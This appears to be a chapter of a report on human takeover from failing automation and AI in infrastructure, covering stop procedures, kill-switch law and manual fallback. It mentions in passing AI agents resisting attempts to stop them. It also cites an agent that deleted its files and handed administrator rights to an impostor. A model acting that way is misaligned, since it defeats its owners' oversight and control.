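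Boeing had assumed that a pilot could respond to an MCAS failure in about four seconds, CBS News reported. The same assumption appeared in federal guidelines, according to a passage of the committee's report quoted by Courthouse News. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose the failure and respond, and judged the result "catastrophic". A Boeing employee wrote to another that "the reaction time was long" and asked whether to raise the system's risk rating, a change that might have led to a more thorough safety review, according to Fortune (2020). Six internal reports over several years mentioned the test, but Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration or the airlines about it, and the rules did not require it to.

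Four seconds may still have been a good estimate of the typical response time despite one slow response, and Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says that another pilot in the same sessions reacted faster. But a design that depends on a response within four seconds needs nearly every pilot to respond that quickly. If four seconds were the median and response times spread as they did in the earlier examples (σ = 0.6), the time-reliability curve, which analysts use for nuclear crews, implies that half of all pilots would miss the four-second limit and about 6 percent would take longer than ten seconds. The test result is consistent with that spread. Test pilots in a simulator are also better prepared for a failure than an airline crew just after take-off.

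The Ethiopian crash also shows that switching off faulty automation may not be enough, because operators may still have to undo what it has already done. The crew disabled MCAS by cutting the power to the motor that was tilting the tail, as Boeing's procedure instructed. By then the tail was far out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast, and the pilots could not turn the hand wheel to move the tail back.

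### Startle and surprise

Startle is a brief reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a bang or a loud alarm. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, and can last until the person finds a new explanation. At a plant, a quiet failure may therefore not startle the operators but still leave them confused for an hour.

The BEA, which investigated the crash of Air France 447, concluded that the co-pilot's excessive first movements of the controls "can be explained by the startle effect" and by emotional shock (quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation). It did not think that startle explained why the co-pilot kept pulling the nose up. It considered several other explanations, including that trying to make sense of the situation had left the co-pilot with too little attention to fly the aircraft.

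Simulator experiments confirm that surprise makes pilots worse at tasks they have practised. In 2013 Stephen Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with a stall, wind shear and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well and much alike when the events came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly. In a study published in 2017, Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from one stall they expected and one they did not. More of the pilots departed from the trained procedure when the stall surprised them.

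These experiments show that surprise does harm, but their samples are far too small to show how often a crew would fail. Even if all 20 pilots in an experiment recovered, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14 percent. Simulators probably also understate the problem, since pilots using them expect something to go wrong.

### What worked on Qantas 32

Qantas flight 32 suffered far more damage in flight than Air France 447 but landed safely. On 4 November 2010, an engine of the Airbus A380 broke apart at 7,000 feet shortly after take-off from Singapore, and debris damaged the aircraft's structure and many of its systems, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). The cause was mechanical, and the crew were dealing with damage rather than malfunctioning automation.

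The crew had time because the aircraft could still fly. They needed about 50 minutes to work through the procedures for the failures the computers reported. Before starting the approach, the captain tested how the aircraft handled at low speed. The aircraft landed more than an hour and a half after the engine failed. On Air France 447, by contrast, the aircraft stalled before anyone opened a checklist.

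Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit. Sullivan (2010) explains that, besides the captain, first officer and second officer, a second captain was training to assess other pilots and a third was supervising that training. While two pilots flew and worked through the failures, the others could check calculations for the landing, and the second officer went into the cabin to look at the damaged wing. The extra pilots had been there from the start, so nobody had to reconstruct the situation. The ATSB found that the flight and cabin crew "managed the event as a competent team" (quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation).

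One success is not enough to determine how much each of these advantages contributed. A standard crew might also have landed the aircraft, though with less checking. But it probably mattered most that the aircraft stayed controllable, because otherwise the five pilots would have had no time to divide up the work.

### Which findings apply to a control room

The takeover times measured in cars and cockpits, which are in seconds, are almost no help in estimating how long a shift team would need. Driving is a well-practised skill, and most of what a driver needs to know is visible through the windscreen. Understanding the state of an industrial plant takes far longer. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a failed AI system has had no such preparation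 and may be out of practice.

Infrastructure operators also have more to take over than a driver, who takes over one car. A grid control room is responsible for hundreds of substations, much as remote staff may be responsible for several driverless cars. At K-water's Hwaseong plant, a team of four would have to decide which of eight AI-controlled treatment processes to take over and in what order. If they took over only one, the AI system might react to their changes by adjusting the others, like two pilots moving the controls at once.

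Operators also cannot always see what the AI system was doing. An autopilot in cruise has a simple task, and the pilot knows which altitude and heading it was holding. A learned controller may have changed a dozen settings in the past hour, and some of those changes may not have taken full effect. Even a driver cannot see the car's internal picture of the road. In about 30 percent of the rapid-closing cases that Wang and Zhou reviewed, the recorded signals showed the vehicle ahead late, inconsistently or not at all, although it was visible on the video. The driver could look at the road and brake, but staff at a plant often depend on the same sensors as the AI system.

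Feedback is also slower at a water works. A driver feels the brakes at once, but a new dose may take an hour or more to show its effect at the far end of the settling basin. An operator who sees no improvement after ten minutes and raises the dose again may overshoot. The works could therefore take hours to stabilise, even if the first command took only a minute.

Other findings do apply to infrastructure, because they concern people more than vehicles. Drills should run until the plant is stable, not just until the first command, because the crew of Air France 447 reacted quickly but never regained control of the aircraft. Planners should allow for the slowest team, as the NRC does, and not just the average one. People also take over better when they expect to and when they get a clear signal to do so. An AI system can give that signal only if it recognises its own limits.

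Like the captain who returned late to the cockpit, an engineer who dials in 20 minutes after a failure has missed the events that explain it, and the people who know them are busy. The engineer would be more useful if the control system kept a readable list of recent AI commands and operator actions, and if one member of the shift team were assigned to brief newcomers.

Operators of a plant with large buffers may be in a situation more like that of the Qantas 32 crew than that of the Air France 447 crew. They can hold a safe setting, share the work and check each step, provided they do not rely only on their screens, which the operators in Ohio did in 2003. Just as a pilot on Qantas 32 could walk into the cabin and look at the wing, a colleague at a substation could check the grid equipment and report by telephone.

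## Stopping an AI system and bringing the plant to a safe state

Operators who take over from a failing AI system also have to keep it from sending more commands. This stops the AI but doesn't make the plant safe, because pumps keep running, valves stay where they are and a hot reactor stays hot. Someone still has to bring the equipment to a safe state, a condition in which it can stay without causing harm. A lift is in a safe state when it is stopped at a floor with its doors open, while an aircraft has to land to reach one.

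Stopping one machine can make another more dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, describes a conventional railway accident at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. An engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town but set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died.

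### Five ways to intervene at a water works

In a hypothetical example, an AI system sets the coagulant dose at a water treatment plant that treats 3,000 cubic metres of river water an hour. A storm muddies the river, raising the required dose to 40 milligrams per litre. A dirty sensor still indicates that the water is clear, so the AI system sets the dose at 15 milligrams per litre. The shift team notices after 40 minutes, by which time 2,000 cubic metres of underdosed water have entered the settling basins. The table lists the team's options from mildest to most severe.

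| Option | What the team does | What happens to the water |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setting | Freezes the dose at its current value | New water keeps getting 15 milligrams, which is too little |
| Remove the AI's permission to send commands | Blocks the AI at the pump's controller and enters a dose of 40 by hand | New water gets enough, provided the team has estimated the dose correctly |
| Switch to a conventional controller | Lets a fixed formula set the dose from the flow and the cloudiness | New water gets roughly enough, unless the formula uses the same dirty sensor |
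| Shut the plant down in sequence | Closes the inlet, stops the dosing pumps, then isolates the basins | No new water enters, and customers use what is in the storage tank |
| Cut the power | Opens the main breaker | Dosing and disinfection stop at once, but river water may keep flowing in by gravity |

Cutting the power is the most drastic option and could result in the worst water quality. Many motor-driven valves stay in position when they lose power, so untreated water could flow through the plant while the team's instruments are without power.

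Holding the last setting works well if the AI system has just lost its connection and its last dose was right. It gives the team time to think and has almost no downside. But engineers need to decide in advance what to freeze. If they freeze the pump's speed instead of the dose per litre, a pump that was delivering 40 milligrams per litre will deliver only 32 when the flow rises by a quarter.

Removing the AI system's permission to act leaves it running, so engineers can watch what it would have done. Perez points out that a model's output becomes an action only when an ordinary program carries it out. People can stop that program by conventional means, such as revoking its password or cutting its connection. The team has to do this before entering a new dose, because an AI system that recalculates every five minutes would soon overwrite that dose. Commands the AI system has already sent,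 such as a filter wash scheduled for the next hour, may still take effect. If the AI system also controls acidity or filtration, the team has to block those connections too. Some AI agents have worked against attempts to stop them, so the block should be in equipment that the AI system cannot change.

Switching to a conventional controller can itself disturb the process. Engineers often make the standby controller follow the current setting so that the dose doesn't jump when it takes over. This helps in most failures, but here the handover would start from 15 milligrams, the dose the team wants to change.

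The order of the shutdown steps matters even at a simple water treatment works. If the team stops the dosing pumps before it closes the inlet, undosed water enters the works. If it leaves the pumps running long after the flow has stopped, concentrated chemical collects in the pipe. With 12,000 cubic metres in the storage tank and customers using 3,000 an hour, the team has four hours before it must restart treatment or find another supply.

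None of the five options corrects the 2,000 cubic metres of water already in the basins. If water takes two hours to cross them, the first underdosed water will reach the filters 80 minutes after the team notices the fault. The team has to divert it or treat it again before then.

At the water works, the team can remove the AI's permission first and choose a dose a few minutes later. For equipment that needs constant control, such as a ship in a narrow channel or a battery that steadies a grid's frequency, the replacement controller has to be ready before anyone disconnects the AI.

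### When the stop itself is dangerous

Machine builders have long distinguished between kinds of stop. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | A small saw, which soon stops by itself |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off | A heavy centrifuge, which brakes under power and would otherwise spin for minutes |
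| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and the power stays on | A robot arm that has to keep holding its load |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. The standard ISO 13850 requires that a single human action can trigger it and that it overrides every other function. An emergency stop can still hurt people. For example, escalators slow gently for ordinary stops, but the emergency button halts them at once, which can throw riders off their feet.

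The categories describe machines, but a chemical process continues after its machines stop. A refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or still reacting. If operators cut the cooling while the reaction is still producing heat, the temperature can rise out of control and the vessel can burst. Engineers therefore work out a shutdown sequence in advance. Sensors and valves that are separate from the normal controls carry it out automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. Designers commonly arrange them so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state.

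These protective systems run on software too. In 2017, according to Perez, investigators found malware, later named Triton, at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Attackers had built it to reprogram the safety controllers, and investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI system with permission to change those controllers could disable the same protection by mistake, so it should not have that permission.

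Stopping one part of a network affects the rest, as when a train halts between stations and blocks the train behind it. The 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard to go back at least three quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. Today the driver calls the signaller by radio or telephone, and the signaller holds the trains behind.

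If someone pulls a passenger alarm between stations, the train now usually keeps going and the driver decides where to stop. This avoids stranding passengers in a tunnel, but they may think the alarm has failed. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. A shift operator who asks a remote control centre to stop an AI system likewise needs quick confirmation, or they may think the request has failed.

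If operators abruptly stop an AI system that is discharging a 100-megawatt battery farm, other plants on the grid have to supply that power within seconds. If the fault allows it, it is safer to warn the grid's control room and then reduce the output gradually. In Spain in April 2025, solar and wind plants that disconnected to protect themselves worsened a voltage problem for the rest of the grid.

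### Who may stop an AI system, and on what evidence

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that a stop button is useless without rules about who presses it and when. Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a technology. In the table, the escalator answers are Perez's, and the water works answers continue the invented example.

| Question | Escalator | AI-operated water works |
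|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The AI's commands at once; the water only gradually |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Perhaps the shift leader, the utility's managers, the vendor or a regulator |
| What evidence justifies a stop? | A visible accident | A disputed sensor reading, a laboratory test or an odd dose |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | The operators know the water, and the vendor knows the model |

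AI agents are harder to stop because several firms may run parts of one system. A model provider can stop the model from answering, the company using the agent can cut its access to tools, and a cloud operator can shut down a server. Each of these steps may leave another part running, and none undoes what the agent has already done. Perez found no law or standard that coordinates a stop across all these firms. The most dependable way for a plant operator to stop an agent is to cut its connection to the plant's own controllers, because the operator can do this without asking anyone else.

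#### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Three of the four questions were in dispute when the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026: who should have the authority to stop the models, what evidence justified a stop and whose judgement of their safety counted. Anthropic did have the technical means to cut off access. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had given Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Axios, which Perez cites, reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

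The government pointed to a way of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do similar things. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Access returned in stages, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass.

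The episode did not involve a plant failure, but a utility whose AI agent depended on one of these models would have lost the agent at short notice, whatever state its equipment was in. A stop ordered from outside can therefore be an emergency for the operator even if the order is justified.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each independently classified 1,400 incidents under rules that Perez had fixed beforehand. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

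| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as withdrawing the product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop inside the system, in real time | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents, or about 80 percent. In 340 of these, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classified legal or institutional authority as missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

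The 80 percent figure is not an estimate of how often an AI failure at a plant would go unstopped. The database contains only reported incidents, and a quick stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news. Most entries concern deepfakes, biased decisions and other harms from information. The rules also don't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop, so a crash that is over in a second is usually recorded as unstopped.

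The classification is also uncertain. In about 80 percent of the incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent did they agree on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements by reviewing cases personally and applying preset rules. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and five needed correction. One rule counts deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, which inflates the share of cases in which only authority was lacking.

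The result for physical harm is the opposite, and it is more relevant to infrastructure. Of the 64 physical cases in which the system was not stopped and something needed to stop it was missing, 51 lacked the technical means. Vehicles, robots and chatbots account for 42 of those 51, so the numbers can't be applied to waterworks or grids. They still support checking that a plant can physically be stopped before arguing about who has the authority to stop it.

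A survey by ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, suggests that many organisations have not checked how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of the more than 3,400 professionals surveyed, 56 percent did not know, 32 percent believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7 percent said it would take longer. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39 percent did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. Only 12 percent had such a process and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI security gap*.

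The survey covers organisations in general and records what people believe rather than how they performed in a drill. An auditor at head office, for example, may not know about a switch that every shift operator can use. Halting the AI within an hour also doesn't guarantee that the plant will be safe within an hour. At the hypothetical water works, another 60 minutes of wrong doses would add 3,000 cubic metres of underdosed water to the basins, and the first of it would be 20 minutes from reaching the filters.

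### Legal powers to stop an AI system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. The provider must build it, and the organisation using the system must assign people who can use it. Perez objects that the Act doesn't define a safe state or specify who may order a stop and on what evidence. Public authorities can't press the button themselves. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a risky system, but may give the company up to 15 working days to comply. The organisation using the system has a more immediate duty to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

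None of these duties applies to infrastructure yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

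Article 14 of the EU AI Act may not cover every AI system that runs a plant. In water, gas, heating and electricity supply, the Act lists only safety components as high-risk, and its preamble describes these as parts that protect people or equipment but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. An AI system that sets the coagulant dose is part of normal production, so a utility could argue that it is not a safety component. A wrong dose can still harm people, so a stop procedure is worth having either way.

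Under Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Developers, service providers and users of the technology must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that they build in a shutdown function, so a company could receive a binding request to use a function it was never required to install. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the central government would work in an emergency, since nobody in particular has to prepare to use it.

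According to Perez, the United States has no AI-specific law that lets an authority halt a running system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 23 July, would create one. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to take these steps after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence.

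One trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) describes as a risky action by the model that its developer did not intend. A company without the required capability could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company could ask for reconsideration of an order within 48 hours but would have to obey it in the meantime. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit for an order and no conditions for restarting.

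The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before newly elected members take their seats. Lieu argues that Washington has had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument", apparently meaning the June directive, and that it needs graduated options instead.

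The bill targets developers above thresholds of computing power and revenue, so it probably would not cover a small dosing model. It would affect a plant mainly through agents built on a large model. The Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when deciding what to require of developers. The requirements could include moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version, which would help only operators who had such a backup or could run the service without AI.

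### Stopping too late and stopping needlessly

People often fail to use a stop that is available. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The difference is encouraging, but two cases are too few to show that the campaign worked.

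Training doesn't remove the problem. Airline rules require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, yet they do so in only about 3 percent of such approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. A shift leader deciding whether to stop an AI system that usually performs well may, like these pilots, have the means and authority to act, but lack a clear rule for when to do it.

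Needless stops also cause disruption. A British train company counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. An AI agent may also accept a false order to stop. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had only copied the owner's display name. A plant's control system therefore has to verify who is giving a remote stop command, but a check that takes several minutes would delay an emergency stop too long.

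The balance between the two errors depends on how severe the stop is. If W is the cost of a needless stop, L the harm from not stopping a real failure, and p the chance that the failure is real, then stopping is worthwhile when

p > W / (W + L)

Suppose an uncorrected wrong dose at the water works causes €200,000 of harm. Removing the AI's permission needlessly costs €2,000 in extra chemicals and labour, so the team should remove it if the chance of a real failure is above about 1 percent. Shutting the plant down needlessly costs €100,000, so the team should do that only if the chance is above about 33 percent.

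In the earlier example of a monitor watching 100,000 doses a year, slightly under 1 percent of the alarms were real. One such alarm would not quite justify even removing the AI's permission, though a quick look at the water might provide enough evidence to do so. When two independent monitors had to agree, 8 of about 18 alarms were real, or 44 percent, which would be enough to justify a shutdown. The calculation assumes that the stop prevents all the harm and that the team knows the probabilities, but neither is certain in a real failure. It also leaves out injuries and deaths, and counting them would lower both thresholds.

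Mild options are therefore worth using early and on weak evidence, and more people can safely be authorized to use them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refinery owners to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A water works could divide authority in a similar way, letting every member of the shift team remove the AI's permission but only the shift leader order a full shutdown. The shift leader should not have to wait for a manager's approval, because the underdosed water would keep moving towards the filters.

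## Keeping the service running without the AI

After a shift team stops an AI system, the team may have to run the plant without the AI for hours or weeks while engineers look for the fault. This is called manual fallback, although it rarely means turning every valve by hand. At the hypothetical water works, a fixed formula could set the coagulant dose while the team checks the result. The team would set the dose itself only if the formula also failed.

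### What manual fallback needs

A plant needs six things to run without its AI system, and lacking any one of them can be enough to interrupt the service.

| Requirement | At a water works | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that do not depend on the failed system | A switch and a dial at the dosing pump | The only manual mode is a page in the AI vendor's software |
| Current data | Flow meters, cloudiness readings, hourly samples | Readings reach the control room only through the AI system |
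| Enough qualified people | Somebody for each group of processes, day and night | The utility cut the posts after automating |
| Written procedures | A printed dose table and start-up sequence | The table dates from before the works changed its chemicals |
| Communications | Radios that work without the public network | Staff rely on mobile phones, which fail in a long blackout |
| A service level the staff can sustain | Steady flow and a safe dose, even if it wastes chemicals | Managers promise customers normal service |

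PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), written by the US president's science advisers, recommends that each sector set "minimum viable delivery objectives", the least it must supply even when parts of its systems have failed. In its example, a water plant that loses its computer controls, sensors or internet links should still deliver clean water using backup systems, extra sensors or manual controls, and its owner should know beforehand how well that will work.

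A lower service level also reduces the work. Suppose customers of the hypothetical water works use 4,000 cubic metres an hour for eight hours, 3,000 for another eight and 2,000 at night. An AI system could adjust every dose as demand changes. A team working by hand could instead treat a steady 3,000 an hour and let the storage tank absorb the difference. The team would then change settings only when the river changes. The daytime peak would draw 8,000 cubic metres from a full tank of 12,000. If treatment stopped at the end of the peak, the remaining 4,000 would last an hour. The simpler routine therefore uses up part of the safety margin.

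### How many people it takes

Somebody has to fill each post 8,760 hours a year. An employee on a 40-hour week works about 1,650 hours a year after holidays, sickness and training, so

staff needed = posts × 8,760 / 1,650 ≈ posts × 5.3

A hypothetical water utility needed 54 operators to staff the ten round-the-clock posts required to run its works by hand. After it installed an AI system, it needed only four posts and let the number of operators fall to 22. In an emergency it can cancel leave and lengthen shifts, but only for a limited time. The table shows how many posts it can fill.

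| Operators who can run the works by hand | For a few days (12-hour shifts, no days off) | For a few weeks (60 hours a week) | Indefinitely (normal hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54, as before the cut | 27 | 19 | 10 |
| 22, all the remaining staff | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| 11, if only half of them know how | 5 | 3 | 2 |

With 22 qualified operators, the utility can fill all ten posts for a few days, so a short drill may look reassuring. Within about a week, exhaustion reduces that to seven posts, and then to four. If half the operators have only ever worked with the AI system, the utility cannot provide full manual service even on the first day. It would have to hire 32 people to restore the old staffing, and new operators need months or years of training.

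The actual staffing numbers depend on the plant. Conventional automation can replace some of the ten posts, and neighbouring utilities may lend staff unless the same fault has hit them. At K-water's Hwaseong plant, each member of the shift team would have to run two treatment processes normally controlled by AI, in addition to their ordinary work.

### Four failures of conventional systems

Operators of AI-run plants have published very little about running them without the AI, so the best evidence comes from conventional systems. None of the four failures below involved AI controlling equipment.

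#### Ukraine's grid, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). To delay the repair, the attackers erased computers and corrupted the devices that carry commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not simply close the breakers again. They also placed thousands of calls to one distributor's call centre, which kept customers from reporting outages.

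After a cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, the distributors sent crews to switch the substations by hand, and power returned within hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016) reports that 30 substations at one distributor, Kyivoblenergo, were disconnected for three hours. If each crew needed an hour to drive to a substation and switch it, ten crews working at once would have been needed to finish in that time, and four crews would have taken nearly eight hours.

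Two months after restoring power, all three distributors were still running under constraints, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). The US investigators advised other companies to plan on the assumption that a breached control system "is actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The same assumption suits a failed AI controller, and it rules out any fallback that sends commands through that controller.

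Ukraine was also a fairly easy case. The rest of the national grid was live, so closing a breaker restored power, and the breaker then needed no further attention. Running a water plant by hand can be harder, because a dosing pump may need a new setting every time the river water changes.

#### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

In March 2019 a ransomware attack locked computers throughout Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. Its smelters kept running with more manual work, which mattered because the metal in a smelter's cells solidifies if the power is off for several hours. But the division that presses aluminium into profiles for cars and buildings had to halt some plants. It was back to about half its normal output within days and to 70 or 80 percent after a week, although the unit that makes building systems was still almost at a standstill.

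After the attack, Hydro's staff worked from printed orders and relied on colleagues who remembered the paper routines. Hydro had people on the factory floor at every site, and the attack mainly disabled the computers that planned and recorded the work. A fault in the controllers that run the machines would have given them much more to do. Hydro later estimated that the attack cost around 800 million Norwegian kroner.

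#### The American ground stop of 13 November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States. Excessive data traffic on its telecommunications network had disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of its 22 en-route control centres, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The FAA traced the excess traffic to two sites, and its network contractor had been installing a new router at one of them. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused the failure (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026), but the FAA had not yet confirmed a cause.

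Roughly 3,500 aircraft were already flying when the FAA halted departures, and all of them landed safely. Controllers could still talk to aircraft and track them because some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. Their workload also shrank as aircraft landed and no new ones took off. If the remaining flight times had been spread evenly between zero and three hours, nearly 1,200 aircraft would have landed every hour.

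Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., after a safety stop of 4 hours and 45 minutes. According to Konkel's *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (2026), the stop delayed more than 10,000 flights, and airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 that day, though not all because of the stop. The FAA seldom imposes nationwide stops. The previous one was in January 2023, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

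#### Restoring power in Spain and Portugal, April 2025

After the collapse of 28 April 2025, grid operators in Spain and Portugal had to restart a grid that had shut down completely. Doing this without outside supply is called a black start. Operators begin with a power station that can start from its own batteries or diesel generator, often a hydroelectric one. The station energises a line and supplies a group of customers whose demand matches its output. This creates a small electrical island, which operators gradually enlarge and then connect to others. Operators in Spain also brought in power from France and Morocco.

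By 15:30, three hours after the collapse, eight islands were running in Spain, according to Power Peak Digest. Attempts to start other islands failed, including in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those regions from their neighbours. Power Magazine reports that some black-start units were hard to start and that wind and solar plants outside the operators' control destabilised the islands.

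Solar panels can endanger an island by reconnecting on their own. Suppose a 100-megawatt hydroelectric plant reconnects a town that should use 20 megawatts. Minutes later, the town's rooftop solar panels switch themselves back on and supply 15 megawatts. The plant suddenly produces far more than its customers need, the frequency jumps, and the island may collapse. The expert group that investigated the blackout wants clear rules for reconnecting rooftop solar panels.

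The national grid operators' telephones kept working, but voice links also failed at local distribution companies and power stations, which had to carry out many of the restoration steps. The panel recommends voice and data links that are independent of public networks and can run for at least 24 hours. Such links would have lasted through the full restoration of both transmission grids, which took about 12 hours in Portugal (until 00:22) and nearly 16 in Spain (until around 04:00).

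### When reducing demand is safe

In aviation, halting departures is a safe fallback because an aircraft at the gate doesn't need a controller and every aircraft in the air will land within hours. The FAA could exempt medical and law-enforcement flights because they were few. Most other passengers lost time and money.

If a grid can meet only 80 percent of demand, its operators can disconnect each district in turn for about five hours a day. This keeps the grid stable but cuts power to home ventilators, traffic lights and water pumps unless they have backup power. Operators can choose whom to disconnect, so they can keep supplying a hospital if it has its own line.

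Water utilities are less able to choose which customers to serve first when capacity falls. Energy and transport companies can do this, but the water sector isn't designed to work that way, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Homes, hospitals and fire hydrants usually share the same pipes. If the pressure falls too far, hydrants run weak and dirty groundwater can leak into the pipes.

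A water utility can lower the quality of its service instead of the quantity. If disinfection fails, it can keep the pipes full and tell customers to boil their drinking water, so that there is still water for flushing toilets and fighting fires. But boiling doesn't remove most chemicals, so this fallback wouldn't help if an AI system had added too much of one. A water works therefore needs enough people and equipment to treat a minimum flow properly, whereas an air traffic service needs very little of either as long as it can stop new flights.

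### When the old method can no longer carry the load

Automation often lets a network grow beyond what people could run without it. With radar, controllers typically keep aircraft on the same route at least 5 nautical miles apart. Without it, they rely on pilots' position reports and may have to leave ten minutes between aircraft, which is 80 nautical miles at 480 knots. At that spacing, a route can carry only one sixteenth as much traffic as the radar minimum allows. Routes are rarely filled to the radar limit, but on a busy afternoon controllers would still have to remove most of the aircraft before going back to the older method.

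Even before the blackout, operators in Spain could also no longer control the grid's voltage adequately by switching shunt reactors manually. More staff could not have solved the problem, because the voltage rose within seconds.

AI could create the same dependence in other places. At a water works where an AI system adjusts the chemical dose every few minutes, an operator with a laboratory test that takes half an hour can still keep up on a calm day. But if the works has used the AI system's precision to treat more water in the same basins, manual testing and dosing may no longer produce safe water at that flow. An operator of 50,000 home batteries could not set each one by hand. Each battery would need a simple program that takes over when the AI system's commands stop, for example by charging and discharging at fixed times or shutting the battery down.

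### What governments advise

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and eight partner agencies advise operators to ensure that every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend setting thresholds for switching back, such as a minimum quality for the AI system's outputs, and including ways to bypass or replace the AI system in emergency procedures. They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need. The guidance does not specify how long the fallback should last or how much of the service it should maintain.

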